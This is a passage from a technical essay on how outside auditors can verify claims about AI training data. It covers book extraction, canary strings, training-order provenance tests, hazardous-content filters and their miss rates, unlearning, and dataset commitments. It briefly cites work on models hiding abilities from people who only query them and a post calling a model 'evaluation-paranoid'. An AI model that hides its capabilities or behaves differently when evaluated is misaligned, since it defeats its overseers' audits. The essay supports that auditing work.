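$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

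where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts the auditor might try and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of plausible continuations. Unlike the bound for canaries, this is an approximation. It treats all continuations as equally likely, and nobody can count them. For a long passage of original prose, however, the number is so small that an exact figure hardly matters. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out formal conditions for when recited text is valid evidence, with court cases in mind.

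If the prompt already contains a passage, a model that repeats it proves nothing about training, since a chatbot can repeat whatever the user types. A model that recites the opening of a well-known novel without being given it has certainly trained on those words, but they may have come from a quotation site. A long passage from the middle of a book is therefore better evidence that the developer had the book.

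Researchers have extracted passages far longer than the minimum. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that the text must be stored in the weights, since a model has nowhere else to get it. Cooper says he and his colleagues recovered the first Harry Potter novel, which is more than 300 pages long, almost word for word from the open model Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the longest near-verbatim passages of the same novel from four commercial models: 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. Even the shortest is about 22 times the minimum. Grok 3 also reproduced about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 1.3% of the book.

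Passages this long leave no reasonable doubt that the models trained on the novel's text, but they don't show where the developers got it. They are also a poor guide to what an ordinary author could find, because few books have as many copies online as Harry Potter.

Claims that a model can reproduce most of a book need more care. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested fine-tuned versions of three leading models on 81 books and reported coverage of up to 85–90% of a book's words. Cooper objects that this measure counts every match of five or more words, anywhere in the book, in generated text about 100 times as long as the book. The prompts could also contain phrases from the book. The study reports no control with books that the models can't have trained on, which would show how many matches arise in other ways. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words,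 as genuine recitation, but can't tell how far the coverage figures are inflated. Cooper has helped to develop competing measures, but the missing control is still a serious gap.

The information-guided probes of Ravichander and colleagues require much less memorisation, because the model only has to restore single surprising words. If a model that was not trained on the book guessed each missing word correctly once in 100 attempts, it would restore five out of ten about once in 40 million tests. But the 1 in 100 rate has to come from some other model, so the objection of Zhang and colleagues applies here too. Several correct answers are good evidence that the model learned the book's details somewhere, but the chance of error is an estimate.

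### The BIG-bench string

Some benchmark makers put a canary in their files to keep their questions out of training data. The canary in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks released in 2022, is a long random identifier that lets developers find and remove the benchmark's files. *BIG-Bench Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, a 2024 post by the researcher Jozdien on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-4's base model had written out this identifier and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do so too. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had entered the training data by mistake.

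The identifier is far too long to produce by chance, so a model that reproduces it must have trained on text containing it. Either the developer didn't filter out documents containing the identifier, or the filter missed at least one.

The identifier alone doesn't show that the test questions were in the training data. It is the same in all the files, and people quote it in papers, code and forum posts, even though a canary is not supposed to spread. OpenAI's admission is better evidence that the questions were in the data. If a model can't reproduce the string, an auditor learns even less, because a developer could have deleted that one line and kept the questions. A separate, unpublicised string for each task would be much more informative.

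### The order of training

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so its order is random even if nobody planted a marker in it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this order to test whether one model descends from another. The test works because language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to the late examples from another model's training run than to the early ones, it probably derives from that run. A separately trained model should show no such pattern, even if it trained on the same texts.

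The test statistic is the rank correlation

$$\rho\bigl(\log p_S(x_i) - \log p_R(x_i),\; t_i\bigr)$$

where $S$ is the suspect model, $R$ an unrelated reference model and $t_i$ the point at which example $x_i$ came up in training. An auditor can shuffle the values of $t_i$ many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high. If the developer shuffled the data, this gives an exact p-value. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but with a million examples the random variation is only about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero.

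The p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. The test also found an apparent error in EleutherAI's documentation, which describes one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters as trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The model showed no correlation with the order of that dataset, but its correlation with the order of the original Pile had a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

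How much text the test needs depends on the auditor's access.

| What the auditor has | Amount of text | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities for chosen texts | 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens | $10^{-8}$ or lower for 25 of 29 Pythia fine-tunes |
| Replies to chosen prompts, text only | 3 million prompts, one predicted token each | 0.00016 (OLMo-7B) |
| Existing text by the suspect model | 640,000 tokens | 0.30 (Pythia-6.9B) |
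| Existing text by the suspect model | 6.4 million tokens | 0.002 (Pythia-6.9B) |
| Existing text, plus copies of the original model retrained on reshuffled data | 640 tokens | 0.0014 (OLMo 2 7B) |

The third and fourth rows come from counting short word sequences that the text shares with each part of the training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues say this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but in their results for Pythia the median p-value fell below 0.05 only at about 1.3 million. The last method needs far less text, but its p-values are approximate and varied widely between trials. It also requires repeating the end of the original training run, which is expensive.

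These tests are more reliable than comparing how similarly two models write, which can make separately trained models look more closely related than a model and its descendant. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how often models gave the same output. Two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same data agreed 80% of the time, while one of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant only 77% of the time.

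The training-order test can show that a company built its product on a particular open model, but not that an unrelated developer used a particular book, which is what most authors want to know. The test also requires the order of the original training data, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result.

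If the makers of a benchmark shuffled its questions before publishing them, they can use the published order to test whether a model was trained on the benchmark. Wei and colleagues describe a test by Oren and colleagues (2023) that checks whether a model finds the published order more predictable than random reorderings. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer can defeat this test by shuffling the questions again before training.

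## Can a model's outputs show that hazardous content was left out?

A long recited passage can prove that a developer used a text. A claim to have left out hazardous content is much harder to check, because the evidence in its favour is that the auditor finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, a search that finds nothing changes the odds that the content was absent as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{nothing found})}{P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found})} = \frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{present})} \times \frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{absent})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{present})}$$

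If the content was absent, the search will almost certainly find nothing, so the numerator of the last fraction is about 1. Suppose 80% of such searches would also find nothing in a model trained on the content. The fraction is then 1/0.8, or 1.25, and an auditor who was 50% confident that the content was absent should become only about 56% confident. But a single passage recited from such content can refute a claim that all of it was excluded.

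### What the claim covers

Most developers claim less than that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of its model's pretraining data for sexual content, personal information and other harmful material. The section on filtering gives no amounts and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to the future. If Beam recited a hazardous passage, it would show that the filter had missed something, but this wouldn't contradict the report.

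Outsiders have run into this problem when checking whether developers exclude benchmarks from training data. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reproduce the BIG-bench canary. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, also on LessWrong, concludes that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

As with GPT-4, the string alone doesn't show that the test questions were in the training data, especially since the makers of many other benchmarks built it into their own strings. Google says that it filters out benchmark questions by other means. If so, it didn't promise to remove all text containing the string, and the model's ability to recite it doesn't show that the filtering failed. An auditor checking a claim about hazardous content would likewise need to know how the developer defined the content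 it intended to remove.

### How the filters work and what they miss

*Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes one filter. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology related to biological threats, then checked that each term was relevant to that risk. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strong version of the filter drops every document that contains at least two of them. It removed 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents.

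A less strict version of the filter runs the flagged documents through a trained classifier and restores many of them to the corpus. EleutherAI used this version for the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it removed 4.96% of documents instead of 9.36%.

The blocklist caught 98% of the hazard-related documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. If a corpus contained 100,000 hazard-related documents, a filter with this detection rate would leave 2,000 of them. The real detection rate may well be lower, because most of the test documents were scientific papers like those that had supplied the blocklist's terms, or rewritten versions of such papers. The ordinary web pages in the test came from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so they couldn't show what it misses.

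*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives another reason for caution about such figures. The researchers compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on this test. But when they added it to their filter as a second step, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

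Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They filtered out medical content as a stand-in for hazardous content because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. The rest of the document stays in the corpus, so a model that recites the harmless opening of a paper to an auditor may never have trained on the part the developer wanted to exclude.

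Filters for toxic language have gaps too. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four of these filters on sentences from Common Crawl. All four passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model labelled as harmful in the category of representation and toxicity. Many of these may not be real misses, since human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences they reviewed that safety models had flagged. They would also have kept 88.5% of those flagged by the filters, so the filters probably remove a lot of harmless text.

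### What filtering does to a model

Both EleutherAI and Chen et al. measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself. EleutherAI also used a version that does not show the model the four options together, and instead measures which answer the model assigns the highest probability to. Guessing would score 25% on every hazard test in the table.

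| Filter | Hazard score, unfiltered | Hazard score, filtered | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, strong, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | General average fell from 56.1% to 55.5% |
| EleutherAI, strong, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | Same model |
| EleutherAI, classifier in last phase, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | General average rose from 56.1% to 57.9% |
| EleutherAI, classifier in last phase, options not shown | 36.3% | 26.8% | Same model |
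| Chen and colleagues | 33.7% | 30.8% | No significant drop |

Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 33% reduction because the model had scored 8.7 points above guessing and lost 2.9 of those points. An auditor with both models would need to ask each one roughly 2,000 questions for a 2.9-point gap to reach two standard errors, but in practice the auditor has only the released model.

Rathi and Radford found larger effects. With token filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With a filter that removed whole documents, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little in biology, but nothing noticeable in more distant subjects. Filtering also became more effective as the models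 grew. It is unknown whether these results hold for weapons knowledge in a commercial model, and Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models could learn a lot from the few examples the filter misses.

Filtering also makes the removed knowledge harder to add later. EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on hazard-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models that relied on earlier post-training safeguards. Chen and colleagues didn't test resistance to fine-tuning.

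### The toxic-text experiment

A developer who says some kind of text was excluded is in effect claiming that its share of the training data is zero, so an auditor might try to estimate that share. Luo and colleagues tested LLMSurgeon, their method for estimating a training mixture from generated text, on three small GPT-2 models. They trained each model on about 12 billion tokens from seven ordinary sources, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens replaced by a collection of toxic prompts. They then added "toxic" to the method's list of categories.

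| True share of toxic text | Estimated share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.90% | +2.90 |
| 10% | 12.00% | +2.00 |
| 20% | 22.73% | +2.73 |

The method ranked the models correctly, and Luo and colleagues suggest using it to decide which models most need expensive safety testing. That seems sensible. They also report an accuracy of 97% to 98%, but they calculate this by subtracting the error in percentage points from 100. By the same measure, an auditor who said the first model had trained on no toxic text would have scored 95%.

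None of the reported models had 0% added toxic text, which is the case an exclusion audit depends on. All three estimates were too high by a similar amount, and a straight line fitted to them gives an estimate of about 2.5% when the true share is zero, though this extrapolates from only three points. Some of the excess may also be real, because the seven ordinary sources probably contained some toxic text of their own. Either way, a small positive estimate can't show that a developer added toxic text. The same method also almost entirely missed some sources that made up between 2% and 3% of a corpus, so a near-zero estimate can't show that the developer left toxic text out.

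### The smallest share an auditor could detect

Counting hazardous texts directly has limits that an auditor can calculate. Suppose that the auditor collects 10,000 texts using neutral prompts and none is hazardous. If the model writes hazardous text at a rate $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{10{,}000}$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

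$$(1-r)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

This bound assumes that the texts are independent and that the auditor recognises every hazardous one. If the auditor's classifier detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.06%.

The bound applies to how often the model writes hazardous text, which may differ greatly from that text's share of the training data. Even if the two were equal, 0.03% of a ten-trillion-token corpus would be 3 billion tokens. LLMSurgeon's estimate of Stack Exchange's share of OLMo-1B's training data was about 36 times too low. If a model underproduced hazardous text to the same degree, finding none in 10,000 samples would be compatible with a training share of about 1%. Post-training that discourages the model from writing about the subject could widen the gap.

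False alarms make small shares even harder to detect. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts will produce about ten false hits in 10,000. If 0.01% of the model's texts are hazardous, there will be about one true hit. The auditor sees around eleven hits instead of ten, when chance alone moves the count by about three in either direction. For $n$ texts, the expected excess in units of its random variation is

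$$z = \frac{0.0001\,n}{\sqrt{0.001\,n}}$$

which reaches 2 only at 400,000 texts. At that size the auditor would expect 400 false hits and 40 true ones. But a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.11% instead of 0.10% would also produce 440, so the auditor would have to know that rate extremely well.

Having an expert read the eleven flagged texts is better, because it removes the false hits and could turn up a passage that refutes the claim. But if the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of about 10,000 texts will contain no hazardous text about 37% of the time.

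An auditor can learn more by starting from known documents. Suppose a crawl would normally contain 1,000 particular hazardous papers, and the model recites one in every 100 papers it trains on. If the developer used no filter, the auditor should expect about ten recitations and would be extremely unlikely to find none. If a filter removed 98% of the papers, 20 would remain, and the auditor would find no recitations about 82% of the time. The test could therefore show that some filtering took place, but could hardly distinguish a filter that removes 98% of the papers from one that removes them all.

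The auditor would have to estimate the rate of recitation from harmless papers of similar age and popularity. This works only if the model refuses to continue both kinds of paper equally often, and commercial assistants usually refuse more often when the paper is hazardous.

### Other reasons why a model produces nothing

Refusal training is the most obvious alternative to filtering. A refusal doesn't show whether the training data was filtered, because developers can train both filtered and unfiltered models to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused held-out medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions.

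I would give little weight to refusal patterns as evidence that a model has hidden hazardous knowledge, even if it declines dangerous questions but answers closely related harmless ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that refusals become more precise the more a model knows about the hazardous field, so an auditor might read this pattern as a sign of such knowledge.

The medical models refused accurately without that knowledge. A commercial service may also block questions with a separate filter, in which case the refusal is not evidence about the model.

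Access to the weights gives better tests. The auditor can leave out the chat template, or measure whether the model finds correct answers more probable than wrong ones, as EleutherAI did. If refusal training only hides the knowledge, the correct answers should still be more probable. Internal activations may help too. Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier reading the activations of filtered models could distinguish medical from other text almost as well as with an unfiltered model, but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A model whose activations barely distinguish the topics within a field may have trained on little of that field. This is an inference from their results, which they didn't present as an audit.

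A developer could also train on the hazardous text and later alter the model to suppress what it learned, which is called unlearning. The model would then score poorly on hazard tests even though the exclusion claim is false. The method in *Mark, Don't Erase* also lowers hazard scores, but it keeps hazardous sentences in the corpus with a special marker in front. It preserves 93% of the original model's score on the general benchmark MMLU.

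Further training on harmless text can help distinguish unlearning from filtering. When EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on Wikipedia articles, an unlearning method called circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the hazardous knowledge returned. The filtered models' scores didn't change. An auditor could run this test with access to the weights, or perhaps through a service that lets customers fine-tune a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss would be a natural candidate, since its weights are public and OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data.

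How quickly a model relearns hazardous material is a less reliable sign that the material was left out of training. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, an unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model than a model trained with medical tokens removed did. It needed only 1.5 times fewer than a model trained on filtered documents, although it improved much more abruptly at the start.

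Two other results make it even harder to tell filtering from unlearning by how fast a model relearns. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining by adding steps that push a model away from it. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as one trained with filtering alone. Very slow relearning could therefore mean that the developer used the unwanted text to suppress what it teaches. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can reverse filtering relatively easily. That result may not apply to models trained on ordinary text, but it is a reason not to treat fast relearning as proof of unlearning.

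Using only text prompts and outputs, an auditor could compare a model's answers to hazard-related questions with and without a passage containing the answer. When EleutherAI gave its models such a passage, the filtered models could use it, but models with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning, often still failed. If a model succeeded only with the passage, that would suggest it had not undergone this kind of unlearning. Failure with the passage would be ambiguous, because a developer can combine filtering with circuit breaking, and an assistant may simply refuse to answer. EleutherAI ran the comparison to study safeguards, so its value for auditing an unknown model is an inference.

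Finally, a model may know little about a hazardous subject because it is generally weak. EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored 43% on the multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a somewhat larger model trained on far more data, scored 65%. That gap is almost three times the effect of the strong filter. An auditor who compared the two models without knowing their history might easily conclude that EleutherAI's unfiltered model had been filtered.

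The best comparison is with a model trained the same way on unfiltered data, but normally only the developer could supply that model. An auditor with text-only access can instead check whether the model does much worse on hazard questions than expected from its general biology scores. This could reveal an unusual gap, but unlearning the hazardous content after training would also produce one.

### Other reasons why a model knows the answer

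Correct answers are weaker evidence against an exclusion claim than recited passages, because some hazard questions are easy to guess. On the full set of biology questions in WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, more than the 40% scored by EleutherAI's strongly filtered model. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question text, so the table above uses a version of the set without those questions.

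EleutherAI had Claude rewrite hazard-related papers with incorrect facts, then added them to the last phase of a filtered model's training, hoping to lower its scores. The scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the biological language helped the model guess. An auditor therefore can't take a higher score as proof that a model learned real hazardous facts.

A capable model may also work out an answer from science that the developer deliberately kept. *Mark, Don't Erase* notes that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. To test whether a model worked out an answer or learned it in training, an auditor can ask about arbitrary details that nobody could derive, such as the sample size in a particular study. A model that gets many such details right has probably trained on text that contains them. The test needs only the model's text outputs,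 and works much like Ravichander and colleagues' probes for surprising words. It can't show whether the model trained on the study itself or a harmless summary.

A model can also learn hazardous content from fragments in permitted documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers selected English documents, but the model still learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that judges whole documents can miss hazardous fragments in the same way.

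Paraphrases are harder to trace. News reports, textbooks and lecture notes may repeat what a paper says without using the terms on a blocklist. Developers can also create paraphrases on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines a safety filter with a step that rewrites unsafe web text into safer narratives. A developer that did this could truthfully say it had removed the original documents, even though the model still learned part of their content. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines a related problem, in which training data contains reworded benchmark questions.

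If the model reproduces a hazardous text's original wording at length, an auditor with text-only access can rule out that it learned the content only from paraphrases. If it doesn't, the auditor can't tell whether the text was left out, because models often learn facts from a text without memorising its sentences. Finding out requires searching the training data by meaning as well as by exact words.

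Knowledge can also come from another model's answers. A developer may filter its web crawl carefully and then train on synthetic text from a model that had no such filter. Tests for distillation can sometimes identify the teacher, but they don't show that the teacher supplied a particular fact. To show that, an auditor would need the synthetic data, or versions of the model from before and after that stage of training. If the knowledge appears only in the later version, the developer's claim that it filtered its pretraining data may still be true. Filtered models can also readily use information from a search tool, so an auditor should switch off web search before testing.

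### Gaps in harmless knowledge

A broad filter also removes harmless documents, which might leave a trace that an auditor could look for. EleutherAI's gentler filter, for example, removed a news story about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. An auditor could ask a model about many such events and about similar events whose coverage never mentions disease. If the model's answers about the first group were much less accurate, a filter for disease-related terms would be a plausible explanation.

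Such questions are harmless, so an assistant has no reason to refuse them, and text-only access is enough to ask them. But the idea is inferred from the removed documents. EleutherAI didn't test whether removing them left gaps in the model's knowledge, or whether an outsider could find those gaps.

Any signal is likely to be faint. A basketball result appears on many pages, and some of them won't mention the pandemic. EleutherAI replaced the documents it removed with other scientific text. The average score on general benchmarks fell slightly with the strong filter but rose with the gentler one. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss even in ordinary chemistry and biology. The more precisely a developer filters, the smaller any such loss will be, and the harder it will be to confirm the filtering.

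Other filters can leave gaps too. Among sentences flagged by at least one of their four toxicity filters, Stranisci and colleagues found that a blocklist of sexual vocabulary had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. An auditor who found a gap in a model's knowledge would therefore have to match it to a particular filter, ideally by comparing many topics that the filters would affect differently.

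EleutherAI has released filtered and unfiltered models with the same architecture, so researchers could test the method on models they already know were or weren't filtered. If it worked, it would provide evidence that a developer had used a broad filter, but it wouldn't show how many hazardous documents the filter had missed.

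## What should an external auditor request besides outputs?

Two developers can train on different data and release models that give the same replies. One may have filtered out a dangerous subject, while the other kept it and trained the model to refuse questions about it. More prompts won't distinguish the two models, so an auditor needs evidence besides outputs.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should also have access to a model's internals and to information about how its developer trained it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a developer can hide a model's abilities from people who only query it, and that auditors who know the training data can choose better tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats output access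 as the minimum for an audit, because outputs come from the actual system, whereas documents can be wrong or out of date. These positions are compatible, so an auditor should keep the ability to prompt the model and also request further access or information, often much less than the whole corpus.

### "We did not train on this publisher's archive"

The easiest way for an auditor to learn much more than outputs reveal is to request a search of the training corpus. The publisher supplies a few hundred distinctive sentences from randomly chosen articles, a neutral arbiter runs the search on the developer's computers, and the publisher learns only how many sentences were found.

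One way to make such a search fast is to sort every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. All copies of a sentence are then next to each other, and a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the list. For ten trillion tokens, this takes about 44 steps.

An exact search misses copies that the developer's cleaning software has altered, so the arbiter should also search for short fragments and for the publisher's web address, if the developer kept it. A match doesn't show where the developer got the article, since other sites may have republished it.

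An external auditor can also request records of how the company collected its data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists crawling, licensing, Anthropic's own products, human annotation and internal generation as data sources. A crawl should leave a log of addresses and dates, and a licence or purchase should leave a contract and an invoice. Anthropic also says that website operators can easily identify its crawler, so a publisher could check its own server logs for visits. Finding none wouldn't rule out that Anthropic used the publisher's articles, because it could have obtained them from Common Crawl or a data vendor. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 and o4-mini models, scored OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data.

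If the developer refuses a search of its training data, the auditor can ask for log-probabilities, which are enough to run dataset inference. The best comparison texts are those set aside at random before training. A developer that never had the publisher's archive can't have set part of it aside, but it could provide held-out articles from similar publishers to show how often the test gives false positives. A publisher could also withhold some randomly chosen articles from publication. The result would still be statistical, and harder to interpret than a search that finds 280 of 300 sentences.

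### "We did not train on a competitor's outputs"

The auditor should first ask to query the base model. This helps show when the resemblance to the competitor appeared, without revealing any training data. If the base model already writes like the competitor's assistant, the cause is in pretraining, perhaps chatbot text from the web or synthetic data. If the resemblance appears only after post-training, the auditor can concentrate on the fine-tuning data and the graders used in reinforcement learning. Copies of the model saved between stages, called checkpoints, would narrow down the cause further.

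The base model would also improve Rawat and colleagues' test for distillation, which needs an earlier version of the suspected student. When testing OpenAI's gpt-oss, they had to use the old GPT-2 XL as a reference, and gpt-oss's own base model would be far better.

To find out who wrote the fine-tuning answers, the auditor needs the answers and their accompanying records, which should name the person or model behind each one. This is a fairly modest request because fine-tuning sets are usually far smaller than pretraining corpora. The auditor can compare the records with bills from AI services and contracts with data vendors. The records also complement the competitor's server logs, which show who collected answers but not who trained on them.

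A vendor may have sold the developer chatbot answers as human work, which would make the developer's records wrong even if the developer was honest. The auditor can check for this by running a style classifier on the purchased answers. This should be easier than looking for their traces in a student model, since Sun and colleagues' classifier nearly always identified which assistant had written an answer.

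### "We filtered hazardous biology"

If a developer claims to have filtered hazardous documents out of its training data, the auditor should ask for the filter's miss rate. To measure it, the auditor secretly plants known hazardous documents in a copy of the unfiltered crawl, runs the filter and counts how many survive. If 10 of 500 survive, the estimated miss rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.6%.

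The auditor can then estimate how many real hazardous documents the filter missed. If experts estimate from a sample that it removed 98,000 of them, and these are 98% of the total, about 2,000 remain. Given the uncertainty in the miss rate alone, the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to 3,700.

An estimate of a filter's miss rate is only as reliable as the set of documents planted to test it. EleutherAI tested its blocklist mostly on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. An auditor should also plant forum posts, lecture notes, translations and paraphrases, and report a separate miss rate for each. The developer must not see the planted documents in advance, and must delete the copy of the data that contains them after the test.

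The auditor also needs to examine the final corpus, because a low miss rate doesn't show that the developer applied the filter to all of its data. The developer may have bought a dataset after running the filter, or generated synthetic text with an unfiltered model.

### Drawing documents at random

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 documents at random from the final corpus and experts find nothing hazardous. The calculation used for a model's outputs then gives the largest share $r$ of hazardous documents that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

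$$(1-r)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx 0.0998\%$$

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the documents are hazardous. This bound applies to the model's training documents, not just its outputs. It assumes the experts recognise every hazardous document. If they recognise only 80%, the bound rises to 0.125%.

The auditor has to choose the documents, and only after the developer has fixed the list, because otherwise the developer could leave out awkward files. The bound applies to the number of documents, not tokens, so a few very long hazardous documents could make up a larger share of the text than of the documents.

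For hazardous biology, 0.1% is far too much, because it would allow 400,000 hazardous documents in a corpus of 400 million. If the filter had left 2,000, a random sample of 3,000 documents would have only about a 1.5% chance of including any. The auditor would have to read about 600,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Targeted search lets an auditor find far more hazardous documents for the same amount of reading. The auditor can search for known papers, technical terms and passages with similar meanings, or have a classifier rank the whole corpus. If the million highest-ranked documents contain 1,800 of the 2,000 hazardous ones, a random sample of 3,000 from that million would contain about five hazardous documents on average, with a more than 99% chance of at least one.

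It makes sense to combine a random sample of the corpus with a search. The sample limits how much the auditor could have overlooked, and the search covers the places where a filter is most likely to have failed. A search alone finds only what it was designed to detect, and if it turns up nothing, the auditor can't state a bound for the rest of the corpus.

### Fixing the dataset with a hash

All these checks assume that the developer shows the auditor the real corpus. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers could in theory make verifiable statements about their data mixtures but typically made general claims that nobody could verify. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra's training data as "diverse datasets" is a recent example.

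A cryptographic hash can at least let an auditor detect later changes to the corpus. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. A developer can publish the hash of its corpus before an audit without revealing any text. If it later hands over a different corpus, the hash won't match.

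The developer can also use a Merkle tree to reveal documents one at a time. It hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the last two steps until one string is left. To show that a document was in a committed corpus of 400 million, the developer reveals the document and 29 other hashes, and the auditor recomputes the final string. An auditor could draw the random sample of 3,000 this way and see no other text.

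The commitment doesn't show that the developer trained the model on this corpus, or that it used no other data. Hashes are also a poor way to search for a text, because a single extra space in the developer's copy changes the hash.

### Proving that the model came from the dataset

Choi and colleagues use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for a protocol that connects a model to its data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original. Instead, the protocol makes a false training record hard to construct, and the verifier checks parts of the record.

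Before training, the developer hashes every document and uses the results to compute a random seed:

$$s = H\bigl(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_n) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the documents, $\circ$ joins strings together and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number the developer picks. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps even one document in the record, the seed changes and gives a completely different order that won't match the saved checkpoints.

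To check the order, the verifier uses the fact that a model remembers a text best just after training on it. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the memorisation score is

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out documents} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the record is accurate, the average score for each stretch of data peaks at the checkpoint saved right after it. Testing 1% of the documents is enough to see the pattern, and takes about 1.3% as much computing power as the training run. If a stretch looks suspicious, the verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

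Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Their checks detected one record spliced together from two training runs and another with invented checkpoints. The checks could also detect when a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

Undisclosed extra data is harder to catch, and it matters most for exclusion claims. The memorisation test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't have the texts. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of GitHub code to one of the run's 18 segments, the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining revealed the discrepancy. If the extra data were spread over half of the segments, retraining five at random would hit at least one of them 98.5% of the time. If it were all in one segment and caused no visible jump in the weights, retraining five at random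 would miss it 72% of the time.

The method doesn't detect small additions, so Choi and colleagues say it can't yet reveal copyright violations. It would also miss a few thousand hazardous documents among hundreds of millions. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training text and nobody can fix the data in advance. The verifier also needs suitable hardware, and the developer has to trust the verifier with its data, code and weights.

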